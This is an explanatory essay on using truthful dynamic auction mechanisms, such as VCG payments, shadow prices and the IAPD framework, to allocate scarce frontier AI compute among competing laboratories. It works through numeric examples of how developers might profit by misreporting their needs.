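# Allocating scarce frontier compute among rival AI developers with truthful dynamic mechanisms

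## Scarce compute, private needs and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is a branch of economics in which the theorist starts from a desired result, such as giving a scarce good to whoever needs it most, and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to it. This is difficult because need is private. Only the people asking know how badly they want the good, and they may not tell the truth. Dynamic mechanism design deals with repeated allocation, where a planner hands out a resource round after round and must keep total use within a limit for the whole period. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) gives as examples sharing chips on research clouds under energy limits and distributing ventilators among regions whose needs differ and change.

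A planner might use the same method to allocate frontier compute, meaning the advanced chips, and the time and power to run them, that developers need to train the most capable AI models. A developer here is an AI laboratory or a government programme that asks the planner for compute, and its quota is the amount it may use in a given period. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Compute is better suited to quotas than data, algorithms or trained models are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that those three are easy to share and hard to restrict, whereas a supplier can withhold a physical chip and computing power is measurable. It is much less clear whether truthful mechanisms would work among competing laboratories, because the theory was first developed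 for bidders who care only about what they themselves receive.

### How scarce compute is

In the spring of 2026 compute was very hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting an H100, an older NVIDIA chip still in heavy use, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity available without a long contract had sold out for every type of chip, and customers had booked everything due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also arranges some of these rentals, so it has a stake in the market, but other accounts agree with it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes outages at leading providers, cancelled products and chip prices up by nearly 50%.

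Much of the pressure came from running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens (the fragments of text models read and write) grows about tenfold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they do not measure demand for training. The same chips can do either job, so a developer that starts a large training run takes capacity away from its own customers.

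Supply is also growing fast. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter it announced in November 2026, up 110% in a year. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put this year's spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion. But money cannot easily bring data centres online sooner. They estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site roughly $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

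In November, rents began to slip. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on SemiAnalysis and the news site The Information, reported that SpaceX had cut the rent of small clusters of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic was giving up about 50,000 older H200 chips. An index of actual rental deals showed that the rent of one Blackwell model, the B300, had fallen 24% since mid-October. The rent of another, the B200, was down about 9% from its peak, though by Parekh's figures it had risen 48% since late August. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers quoted in the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said that some startups had rented more than they could use.

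Training compute is not necessarily plentiful now. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters, the kind that large training runs need, were getting more expensive, some of them significantly. Musk is a seller and has a strong incentive to talk prices up, but the split is plausible because many small clusters do not add up to one large machine. The evidence supports concluding only that small blocks of compute have become easier to find and that large connected ones probably have not.

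### Who hands it out now

Most frontier compute is sold through private, one-to-one contracts, and the prices are seldom made public. According to SemiAnalysis, AI laboratories dominate the four- to five-year deals, which cover clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. During the shortage, sellers could insist on larger prepayments and choose start dates. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that the biggest technology companies order directly from the chip maker years ahead. Rivals also sell compute to one another. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and says either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

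Managers allocate compute within a company. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free compute for its core services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). These decisions can redirect a lot of hardware, since Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Google has also run an internal market among its teams. Public programmes subsidise compute for researchers and firms outside the large companies, and usually choose recipients from written applications.

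None of these channels is a truthful dynamic mechanism for rival laboratories. Contracts go to buyers who sign early and can prepay, and managers and review panels rely on judgment. The theory needed for such a mechanism is also young. Dai and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to combine efficient allocation, long-term limits and honest reporting in this kind of problem. Yin and colleagues made that attempt in 2022, and they assumed that every bidder's needs follow the same statistical pattern.

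### A public pool and a legal cap

A planner might want such a mechanism in two settings. The first is a public pool, where one or more governments own or rent a stock of chips that several developers want to use. The planner controls the hardware and has limited chip-hours, power and money. Such a pool would start small. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and its plan for public-backed "gigafactories" drew 76 expressions of interest in June 2025 but had led to no construction a year later.

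In the other setting, developers have their own chips, but a law or treaty caps the total compute they may use for training, and a regulator divides that amount among them. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute policy, without endorsing it. Proposals to pace AI development by limiting compute would need a rule for dividing the permitted amount.

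If a developer can rent an equivalent cluster for $8 million, a place in the public pool is worth at most $8 million to it, however lucrative the model it plans to train. Under a cap, it has no lawful substitute, so permission to train could be worth many times the rent of the chips. Falling rents like those of November therefore reduce demand for a public pool but don't ease the scarcity under a binding cap.

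### Three developers and one block

In each round, every developer has a private value, which is what a unit of compute is worth to it. Only the developer knows this value. A laboratory with a model ready to train may value a cluster far more than a laboratory still cleaning its data, and an outsider can hardly tell the two apart. Each developer sends the planner a report of its value, which may not be truthful. The mechanism is the rule that turns all the reports into allocations and payments. The planner announces this rule beforehand and cannot change it after seeing the reports.

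Suppose that developers A, B and C want the same block of compute, worth $10 million to A, $7 million to B and $4 million to C. The planner would like A to have it. (That is efficient in the narrow sense that the block goes where its private value is greatest. The public might prefer something else.)

The simplest rule gives the block to the developer with the highest claim and charges nothing. If A truthfully reports $10 million, B can report $11 million and win a block worth only $7 million to it. A will foresee this and report $12 million, and because exaggeration carries no penalty, the bidding stops only at the largest claim the planner will accept. Once all three developers make that claim, the planner learns nothing from their reports. If it then draws lots, the expected value of the block is (10 + 7 + 4) / 3 = $7 million, which is $3 million less than if A received it.

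Charging the winner its own claim gives developers a reason to understate their needs rather than exaggerate them. If A claimed 10, it would pay 10 for something worth 10 and gain nothing, so it tries to claim just over 7. But it has to guess what B will claim, and if it guesses too low and claims 6, B wins.

A second-price auction removes the guesswork. The highest report still wins, but the winner pays the second-highest report. If everyone reports honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows B's possible outcomes when A reports 10 and C reports 4, with all figures in millions of dollars.

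| B's report | B's gain when the block is free | B's gain under the second-price rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 7 | 7 − 10 = −3 |

In general, a developer faces a price equal to the highest report among its rivals, which its own report cannot change. Its report determines only whether it buys at that price. The developer wants to buy exactly when its value exceeds the price, and an honest report achieves this. Overstating its value changes the outcome only by making it buy at a price above that value, and understating only by making it miss a purchase at a price below it. The argument assumes that a developer cares only about its own block and its own money, not about who gets the block if it loses.

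### The VCG payment

The second-price auction is a special case of the VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, whose papers appeared between 1961 and 1973. The planner chooses the allocation with the greatest total reported value, and then charges each winner the loss that its presence imposes on the others. Let W be that greatest total, W₋ᵢ the greatest total that the planner could reach if developer i stayed away, and uᵢ the value that i reported for what it receives. Developer i pays

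pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − uᵢ).

With one block, A's presence deprives B of a block worth 7, so A pays 7, as before. Suppose instead that there are two blocks, and that A values a first block at 10 and a second at 6, B at 7 and 3, and C at 4 and 1. The best allocation gives one block each to A and B, for a total of 17. Without A, the others would get 11 (one block to B, one to C). With A, they get 7, so A pays 4. Without B, A would take both blocks, for a total of 16. With B, A gets 10 and C nothing, so B pays 6. B pays more than A for an identical block because B displaces A's second block, worth 6, while A displaces C's first, worth 4.

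A developer cannot gain by lying here, for much the same reason as before. Its gain, which is its true value minus its payment, equals its true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus W₋ᵢ. Its report cannot affect W₋ᵢ, which is calculated without it. The planner maximises the rest of the sum if the developer tells the truth, so a lie can only reduce the developer's gain or leave it unchanged.

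Dai and colleagues say that VCG aligns individual incentives perfectly with efficiency but cannot enforce limits that span multiple rounds.

### Two things called a budget

The planner's long-term constraint limits the total energy, chip-hours or planner's own money that can be used over the whole horizon. In the notation of Dai and colleagues, total consumption over T rounds may not exceed Tρ, where ρ is the average amount available per round, and the planner may face several such limits at once. Suppose a public pool has power for two blocks over three months, and the highest private value for a block is 6 in the first month, 10 in the second and 9 in the third. A monthly VCG auction awards a block whenever anybody wants one, so the power is gone after two months and the developer with a value of 9 gets nothing.

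A developer's cash limit, the most it can pay, causes a different problem. In the single-block example, if A values the block at 10 but can raise only 5, it cannot safely report more than 5, because it might then owe a price it cannot meet. B reports 7, wins and pays 5. The block yields 7 instead of 10, even though the planner has plenty of power. The literature calls both the planner's limit and the developer's limit a "budget", but a result about one seldom carries over to the other. Dai and colleagues study the planner's constraints and leave cash-limited bidders to a separate line of work.

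### Degrees of truthfulness, and regret

Under the single-round VCG mechanism, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good for a developer as any other report, whatever its rivals do. The developer therefore does not need to estimate its rivals' values, honesty or competence. A regulator could explain why truthful reporting is dominant to a laboratory's finance department in a few minutes, which is a modest practical advantage.

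When rounds are linked, the payment for a single round no longer deters lying. If the planner adjusts its terms in light of past reports, a developer may lie today to get better terms next month. The Incentive-Aware Primal-Dual framework (IAPD) of Dai and colleagues therefore aims for a weaker property, a near-truthful equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each developer's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. IAPD uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires strategies to be best replies at every later stage, given what each developer has by then inferred about the others. The equilibrium is near-truthful if, in at least a fixed share of the rounds, no report differs from the true value by more than an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

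This concession matters because a developer now has good reason to be honest only if it expects its rivals to follow their equilibrium strategies. A proof that one near-truthful equilibrium exists does not rule out others in which developers behave differently, and developers that distrust each other may not settle on the one the planner intended.

The usual measure of a mechanism's performance is regret, the total value lost compared with the best allocation the planner could have chosen with hindsight under the same long-term constraint. In the three-month example, the best choice was to skip the first month and collect 10 + 9 = 19. The monthly auction collected 6 + 10 = 16, so its regret is 3. Regret does not include payments. In the model of Dai and colleagues, the planner uses payments to keep developers honest and does not return them.

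A planner who does not know in advance how values are distributed must, in the worst case, accept regret that grows in proportion to √T, even if every developer is honest. The loss per round then falls towards zero, but slowly. If values lie between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, which can be large, √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Over 60 rounds it is nearly 8, or about 0.13 per round. This guarantee is therefore much more reassuring for a cloud that assigns jobs every few minutes than for a planner who awards one cluster a month for five years.

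## How a shadow price keeps allocation within a long-term budget

In the three-month example, the monthly auction used scarce power on a block worth 6. If the planner had set an internal price between 6 and 9 for the power that one block uses, it would have refused the first request and granted the other two. Economists call this a shadow price. The planner subtracts it from the value of every request before choosing, which turns one large problem into separate monthly decisions. The right price depends on requests that have not arrived yet, so the planner has to find it by trial and correction.

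### Choosing a winner and adjusting the price

Suppose for now that every developer reports honestly, and that power is the only constrained resource. Each round has three steps.

1. Each developer reports its value v for the block. The planner also sees c, the power that the developer would consume.
2. The planner computes an adjusted value, v − λc, for each developer, where λ is the current shadow price. The highest adjusted value wins. If all of them are negative, or the remaining budget cannot cover the winner's consumption, nobody gets the block.
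3. The planner updates the price by the rule λ ← max(0, λ − η(ρ − c)). Here c is the winner's consumption (zero if nobody won), ρ is the budget per round, and η is the step size, which sets how strongly the price reacts.

Suppose the shadow price λ is 0.4, the budget per round ρ is 0.5 and the step size η is 0.1. Developer A has a value of 0.8 and would consume 0.9, so its adjusted value is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.44. Developer B has a value of 0.6 and would consume 0.3, so its adjusted value is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48. A values the block more, but B wins because A would use three times as much power. B's consumption is below the budget per round, so λ falls to 0.4 − 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.38. If A had won, λ would have risen to 0.44.

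If the same two requests come back every round, B keeps winning until λ drops below 1/3, the price at which the two adjusted values are equal. A then wins once, λ jumps up again, and the allocation settles into a cycle of two rounds for B and one for A. Each cycle uses 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5, exactly three rounds' budget, and yields an average value of 0.67 per round. No other division of the rounds does better within the budget. Always choosing A would use up the power after 56% of the horizon and average 0.44 per round, while always choosing B would average 0.6 and leave 40% of the power unused.

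*The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) analyses a family of such rules called dual mirror descent. "Dual" refers to the price side of the problem and "primal" to the allocation side, hence the common label "primal-dual". At any price, the sum of the winners' adjusted values plus the price times the whole budget is a ceiling on the best value attainable in hindsight, and the rules adjust the price to lower that ceiling. In the repeated example, the ceiling is 0.68 per round at both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.3, and 0.67 at λ = 1/3, where it equals the true optimum. The slope of one round's contribution is ρ − c, so each update is a small step downhill. Another rule in the family multiplies the price by exp(−η(ρ − c)) instead of subtracting, and would have moved λ from 0.4 to 0.392 after B's win.

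The planner can't exceed the budget, since it refuses any request the remaining power cannot cover, but it might run out early and have to turn away good requests at the end. Balseiro and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the budget lasts until roughly the final √T rounds, whatever sequence of requests arrives. This is because the price cannot climb for long. If values are at most 1 and λ exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 in the example, any request that consumes more than ρ has a negative adjusted value, so the planner refuses it and the price falls. Because overspending raises the price, this limit on the price also limits overspending.

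### What honest reports guarantee

The method performs best when every round's requests come independently from the same probability distribution, which the planner need not know. Balseiro and colleagues show that regret is then at most of order √T. An earlier version, *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020), required revenue functions to be concave, which roughly means diminishing returns. The later proof drops that condition and allows all-or-nothing decisions, which a planner needs when it cannot award half a cluster.

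The earlier figures for √T left out constants, which matter here. If values and consumptions are at most 1, ρ = 0.5 and the starting price is zero, the bound on the loss is about 2 + 3√T. Over 10,000 rounds that is 302, or 0.03 per round. Over 60 rounds it is 25, or 0.42 per round, while the best possible allocation in the repeated example earns only 0.67 per round. Actual losses may well be much smaller.

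No planner can improve on the √T order in every case. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, study a planner who can accept a limited number of candidates and must judge each one on arrival. In a 10,000-candidate version of an example they take from Robert Kleinberg, each candidate has a 46% chance of being strong, a 2% chance of being middling and a 52% chance of being weak. Whether a middling candidate deserves a place depends on how many strong ones will turn up. That number typically varies by about 50, a sizeable fraction of the 200 middling candidates, and the planner must decide on most of them before knowing it.

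Dai and colleagues cite this lower bound for planners who do not know how values are distributed, but the planner in Kleinberg's example knows all the probabilities. The example is hard because the share of middling candidates shrinks as the horizon grows. For a fixed, known distribution with finitely many values, Arlotto and Gurvich prove that a policy can keep regret below a constant however long the horizon is. The policy must react to the remaining budget, because a planner who sets its acceptance probabilities in advance generally has regret of order √T even in this easier setting.

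When request values are continuous, regret grows at intermediate rates. Zhang (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption*, considers requests whose value and size both vary uniformly and independently between 1 and 2. If capacity equals expected total demand, 1.5T, regret is of order T^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. If capacity is 1.4T, regret is at most of order (log T)². The rates differ because the planner has trouble locating the cut-off between acceptance and refusal when little demand lies near it. For a short programme, these rates are no real improvement on √T. Ignoring constants, (log T)² is 85 at T = 10,000, compared with 100 for √T, but at T = 60 it is 17, compared with 8.

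### When demand can jump

All of these results hold only if the future resembles the past. The guarantee is much weaker under adversarial demand, where requests may arrive in the worst possible order. In the long run, dual mirror descent then guarantees only a fraction of the best value in hindsight, equal to ρ divided by the largest possible consumption. With ρ = 0.5 and a maximum consumption of 1, the fraction is one half. According to Balseiro and colleagues, no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction without further assumptions.

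Regret can grow in proportion to the number of requests, T, even without a malicious adversary. *A Single-Sample Polylogarithmic Regret Bound for Nonstationary Online Linear Programming* (2026) gives an example with two possible futures. Values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 during the first half of the horizon. In the second half they either stay there or jump to between 2 and 3. Suppose the planner can serve half of all requests. If it expects no jump, it spends half its budget early, and if a jump then comes, it loses 0.375T compared with having saved everything. If it saves everything and no jump comes, it loses 0.125T. The two futures look identical until the midpoint, so every policy has regret proportional to T in at least one of them. A research breakthrough halfway through a five-year compute programme could cause such a jump.

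Milder disturbances cause less regret. If outside events distort r of the requests, Balseiro and colleagues find that regret is of order √T or r, whichever is larger. If demand repeats in cycles of q rounds, regret is of order √(qT), as long as the planner adapts the step size to the cycle. However, a single lasting shift in demand can make regret proportional to T.

Another response is to compare the planner with a weaker benchmark. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the best of F candidate policies whose cumulative spending always stays within D of a schedule the planner sets in advance. If the planner sees values and consumptions before deciding, the resource is divisible, and the ratio of value to consumption is bounded, the planner's loss against the best candidate is of order D√(log F). This loss does not depend on the horizon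 length T, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. If the resource is an indivisible block, the planner has to choose winners partly by lot, which adds a term of order √T. A public programme could therefore do nearly as well as any candidate policy that roughly follows its schedule, but it would have no such guarantee against a policy that saves compute for a late breakthrough.

### How a misreport pays

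Developers have reasons to lie to a planner who uses this method. In the original example, if the planner charges nothing, A can report 0.85 instead of 0.8, which raises its adjusted report to 0.49 and takes the block from B. Dai and colleagues distinguish two effects of such a misreport. The direct effect is that the current winner changes. The indirect effect is that the change in consumption makes λ 0.44 instead of 0.38, so every later round starts from a different price.

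A VCG payment in each round removes the gain from the direct effect. The winner pays for its consumption at the shadow price, plus the highest adjusted report among its rivals. If A exaggerated to win a block worth 0.8 to it, it would owe 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.48 = 0.84 and lose 0.04. As in the second-price auction, a developer that cares only about the current round cannot do better than report truthfully.

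This payment covers the loss that a winner causes its rivals in the current round, but not the effect of the winner's consumption on λ. A patient developer can exploit this by underreporting its value. In this example, λ, ρ, η and B's requests stay as before, but A's value is 0.86 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, with consumption of 0.9 in both. A can report either its true value or 0.8 in the first round. In the second, it reports truthfully and wins either way.

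| | A reports 0.86 (the truth) | A reports 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first round | A | B |
| A's gain in the first round | 0.86 − 0.84 = 0.020 | 0 |
| Shadow price in the second round | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| A's payment in the second round | 0.864 | 0.828 |
| A's gain in the second round | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| A's total gain | 0.056 | 0.072 |

By under-reporting, A gives up 0.02 in the first round and saves 0.036 in the second. A benefits from lying if it values a gain in the next round at more than about 56% of the same gain now. A laboratory that plans training runs years ahead would easily meet that condition.

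B may also under-report, for the opposite reason. In the original example, where A's value is 0.8, an honest B wins, pays 0.56 and gains 0.04. If B loses on purpose, A's heavy power use raises λ to 0.44. B's payment in the next round is then 0.536 instead of 0.572, because a higher price for power handicaps A more than B. This saving of 0.036 is slightly less than the 0.04 B gave up, but the price difference persists, so B is ahead after two further rounds if the same requests return. Manipulation can therefore make the shadow price too high or too low, depending on who is manipulating and how much power their rivals use.

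To charge for the indirect effect too, the planner would have to work out how every later round would have gone at a different price, including what developers would have reported. Dai and colleagues conclude that nobody can isolate this effect after the fact.

A smaller step size weakens each lie. In A's case, the saving in the second round is (0.9 − 0.3)² × η, or 0.36η. The step size that minimises the regret bound given above is about 1.33/√T, which is 0.013 for 10,000 rounds and 0.17 for 60. The saving is then about 0.005 in the long programme and 0.06 in the short one. A planner with few rounds needs a responsive price to stay on budget, and that responsiveness gives each developer more influence over it. (A sluggish price is not safe either, since a distortion also takes longer to fade.)

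Ethereum, a blockchain whose users pay to have transactions processed, has used a price much like this one since August 2021. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) explains that the fee rises when the latest block of transactions used more computation than a target and falls when it used less. An empty block cuts the fee by one eighth. The network destroys this base fee, and users add a small tip for the "miner" who assembles the block. Tim Roughgarden had earlier found that honest behaviour is optimal for miners who care only about the current block.

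*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion. A miner can leave a block empty, which lowers the base fee. It forgoes that block's tips, but if it also assembles the next block it collects larger ones, because users have more left to offer. If tips normally equal 4% of the base fee and users keep half of the usual tip, the paper's formula implies that this is profitable for a miner with more than about 28% of the network's power. One participant already held over 30%. A large user can start the same manipulation by bribing a miner to leave a block empty, and at those tips the user gains if it needs more than about a third of a normal block. These results come from a model with steady demand, not from observed attacks, but the user's case is close to that of a developer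 holding back. In a compute pool with three or four laboratories, any one of them could easily account for a third of demand.

Azouvi and colleagues also test ways to weaken the attack. Halving the step size roughly doubles the share of power that a miner needs, but the fee then follows real changes in demand more slowly. A plain average over the last few blocks helps the attacker, because the fee stays low for longer and leaves more chances to profit. An average that gives older blocks geometrically smaller weights made the attack much less profitable in their simulations and slowed the fee's response only slightly.

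## A mechanism that makes misreporting unprofitable

The defences that Azouvi and colleagues tested make a manipulated price react more slowly or for a shorter time. The IAPD framework instead changes the shadow price only at set dates and imposes a small expected loss on any developer that misreports between them. Dai and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The block still normally goes to the developer with the highest adjusted report. IAPD keeps the payment already described and adds an occasional random offer.

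### What each developer pays

In the example of A and B, each developer effectively faces a take-it-or-leave-it price. B's price is 0.56 (0.12 for its power plus A's adjusted report of 0.44). A's price is higher, at 0.84, mainly because A would use three times as much power. If every rival's adjusted report is negative, the winner pays only for its own power.

A developer therefore gains nothing in the current round by lying, but often it loses nothing either. B pays 0.56 whether it reports 0.57, 0.6 or 1, so in this round it has no reason to prefer 0.6. A slight hope of gaining in later rounds could lead it to report another number.

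### Holding the price still

That hope depends on being able to change λ. IAPD divides the horizon into epochs, blocks of rounds in which the planner holds λ fixed. In the earlier two-round example, A raised its total gain from 0.056 to 0.072 by under-reporting in the first round. If both rounds belong to one epoch, λ stays at 0.4. A then gains 0.02 in the first round and 0.06 in the second if it reports honestly, but only the 0.06 if it under-reports in the first.

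A's lie still affects the next epoch, because the planner sets the new price from what the winners have consumed. But A now has to wait for its reward. If it discounts the future by 10% a round, a gain 100 rounds away is worth less than 0.00003 of the same gain today. Freezing the price does little to deter lies in the last few rounds of an epoch, when the wait is short.

### Random offers

In each round, the planner skips the auction and explores with probability 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of rounds in the epoch. To explore, it picks one of the K developers and a price p between 0 and 1, both at random. The developer gets the block and pays p if its report is at least p. Otherwise the block stays idle. Developers submit their reports before they know whether the round is an exploration round.

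Suppose that A, with a value of 0.8, reports 0.9 and receives such an offer. The lie makes no difference if p is below 0.8 or above 0.9. If p falls in between, which happens with probability 0.1, A buys at a price above its value and loses 0.05 on average. The expected loss is therefore 0.005. In general it is (u − v)²/2 for a report u and a true value v, whether the developer overstates or understates. Allowing for the chance that the round is an exploration round and that the offer goes to this developer gives

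expected penalty in one round = (u − v)² / (2K|E|).

With three developers and epochs of ten rounds, A expects to lose only about 0.00017 by exaggerating. If 1 stands for $10 million, that is about $1,700 for overstating its need by $1 million. This penalty can deter A only if freezing the price has reduced A's expected gain from exaggerating to less than $1,700.

### Why large lies belong at the end of an epoch

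In their proof, Dai and colleagues compare the expected penalty for lying with what a developer could gain from it. Let γ be the developer's discount factor, so that a gain n rounds away is worth γⁿ times the same gain now. Suppose the developer considers lying with n rounds left before λ can change. The lie cannot help it in the current epoch, because the payment rule removes any profit in ordinary rounds and the possible random offer imposes the expected penalty above.

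Any benefit must come in later epochs. Because values, consumptions and shadow prices all have upper limits, the lie can improve the developer's result in any later round by at most some constant C. Added up over all later rounds and discounted, the benefit is at most

C γⁿ / (1 − γ).

With a single constraint, C is 2(1 + 2/ρ), or 10 when the budget per round ρ is 0.5. The penalty is the same throughout the epoch, but this upper bound on the benefit shrinks exponentially as n grows.

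With three developers, a discount factor of 0.9 and an epoch of 1,000 rounds, a developer who tells a lie of 0.1 loses 0.0000017 in expectation. The lie can gain the developer at most 100 × 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds left in the epoch. This is less than the loss when n is at least 170, so a developer has no reason to tell such a lie in the first 830 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, n would have to be about 2,000, twice the length of the epoch, so the argument would not rule out such a lie in any round.

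A developer might also base its reports on what its rivals did earlier in the epoch. Dai and colleagues address this by considering an equilibrium in which reports depend only on the shadow price, the round number, the developer's current value and everyone's current consumption. If all its rivals report this way, and the planner's rule also ignores the epoch's history, a developer gains nothing by using that history.

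In this equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − 1/|E|, a given developer misreports by 1/|E| or more in at most

log(1 + 4(1 + 1/ρ)K|E|⁴) / log(1/γ)

rounds of an epoch. The logarithm grows slowly, so in very long epochs large lies become a negligible share of reports. In short epochs the bound is useless. With three developers, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it permits 121 large lies in an epoch of ten rounds, and it drops below the length of the epoch only when the epoch has about 240 rounds.

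Smaller lies can change the winner only when two adjusted values are within 2/|E| of each other. Dai and colleagues assume that consumption varies smoothly from round to round instead of jumping between a few fixed levels. This assumption makes such near-ties rare, so the number of wrong awards in an epoch grows with K² but only logarithmically with the epoch's length.

### What the proof takes for granted

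The mechanism relies heavily on the developers being impatient. The planner does not need to know γ, but γ must be below 1 and must not approach 1 as the programme gets longer.

The model also assumes that each developer's value is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, independently in every round and independently of its rivals' values. An urgent need this month therefore doesn't help predict next month's need. The distributions may differ between developers. Developers know one another's distributions, but the planner knows none of them. Yin and colleagues could do without payments because they assumed identical distributions, which let a planner catch a liar by comparing its reports with everyone else's. When distributions differ, an unusual pattern of reports doesn't prove that a developer is lying, so IAPD has to use payments.

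Consumption must be public knowledge. If A could report its power use as 0.3 instead of 0.9, its price in the example would fall from 0.84 to 0.60, and the mechanism would not penalise the misreport.

Developers must also believe that the planner will follow its own rules. Convincing them is difficult because the rules sometimes require the planner to keep a price that is obviously too low until the epoch ends, or to leave a block idle because one randomly chosen developer declined a random price. A public body might well break these rules under pressure from a laboratory with an urgent project.

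A mechanism with low regret can still leave developers worse off than one with higher regret, because the planner keeps the payments and regret doesn't include them. In the first single-block example, a free lottery gives the developers $7 million in expectation, while a second-price auction leaves them $3 million after payment. They would have reason to oppose the auction unless the planner returned the money in some form, and a refund that depended on their reports could bring back the incentive to lie.

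### Two ways to revise the price

IAPD allows different methods of setting the next epoch's price. The simpler one is Follow-the-Regularised-Leader (FTRL), a standard technique for making repeated decisions with incomplete information. When there is one constraint, FTRL adds up all consumption so far, subtracts ρ for every round so far, and multiplies the result by a step size. This gives the new price, which the planner keeps between 0 and 1/ρ.

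Short epochs let the planner correct a bad price sooner, but every epoch adds a final stretch in which a developer may gain by lying and, on average, one exploration round. If T rounds are divided into L equal epochs, the losses from these two sources grow like L, while the loss from outdated prices grows like T/√L. The two growth rates are equal when L is T^(2/3), which means epochs of T^(1/3) rounds. Regret is then of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, that is 464 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for the √T regret that a planner can achieve when everyone is honest.

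Dai and colleagues call this gap the price of incentives. They show that a better formula alone can't close it. If consumption in each epoch could be anything, any method that changes the price this rarely would have worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3).

Under IAPD, though, consumption is fairly predictable. Because most reports are nearly true, the planner has a good record of past values. For any price, it can work out who would have won each past round and how much power they would have used, and use this to forecast consumption in the next epoch. A variant called optimistic FTRL builds such forecasts into the update, and its losses depend only on the forecast errors. A good forecast reduces the error over an epoch from as much as |E| to random variation of about √|E|. The loss from outdated prices then falls to order √T however the planner divides the horizon. If it chooses √T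 epochs of √T rounds, total regret is also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The forecast depends on the new price, and the new price depends on the forecast. The planner therefore needs a fixed point, a price that the update rule returns when given the forecast for that same price. Sometimes none exists. Suppose the record contains only A's and B's original requests, repeated every round, and past overspending alone would set the price at 1/3. At any price just below 1/3, A wins and the forecast shows overspending, so the rule returns a price above 1/3. At any price just above 1/3, B wins and the forecast shows underspending, so the rule returns a price below 1/3.

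A more varied record eases this problem because past awards switch at different prices, so the forecast changes gradually. Dai and colleagues prove that, if consumption varies smoothly, an approximate fixed point exists with high probability and is good enough for the √T result.

The constants are again large. For FTRL with three developers, one constraint, ρ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a smoothness constant of 1, the published formula gives a regret bound of about 34,000 over 1,000 rounds, although the total value at stake cannot exceed 1,000. The bound falls below the total value at stake only after several hundred million rounds. Proofs like this one are usually pessimistic, and the mechanism may perform far better, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any plausible compute programme.

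Exploration also takes up a large share of a short programme. A planner that awards one cluster a month for five years would have epochs of about four months with FTRL and about eight with the fixed-point method, so it would replace roughly one auction in four, or one in eight, with a random offer. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chosen developer declines half of these offers and the cluster stands idle for the month.

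### Several blocks at once

A planner with N identical blocks in each round can use an extended version of IAPD, provided that each extra block is worth no more to a developer than the one before. A training run that is worthless with fewer than ten blocks breaks this condition. Developers report a value for a first block, a second block and so on. The planner subtracts the cost of power at the shadow price from each reported value and awards the blocks to the N highest net values. Winners pay for power plus a VCG payment.

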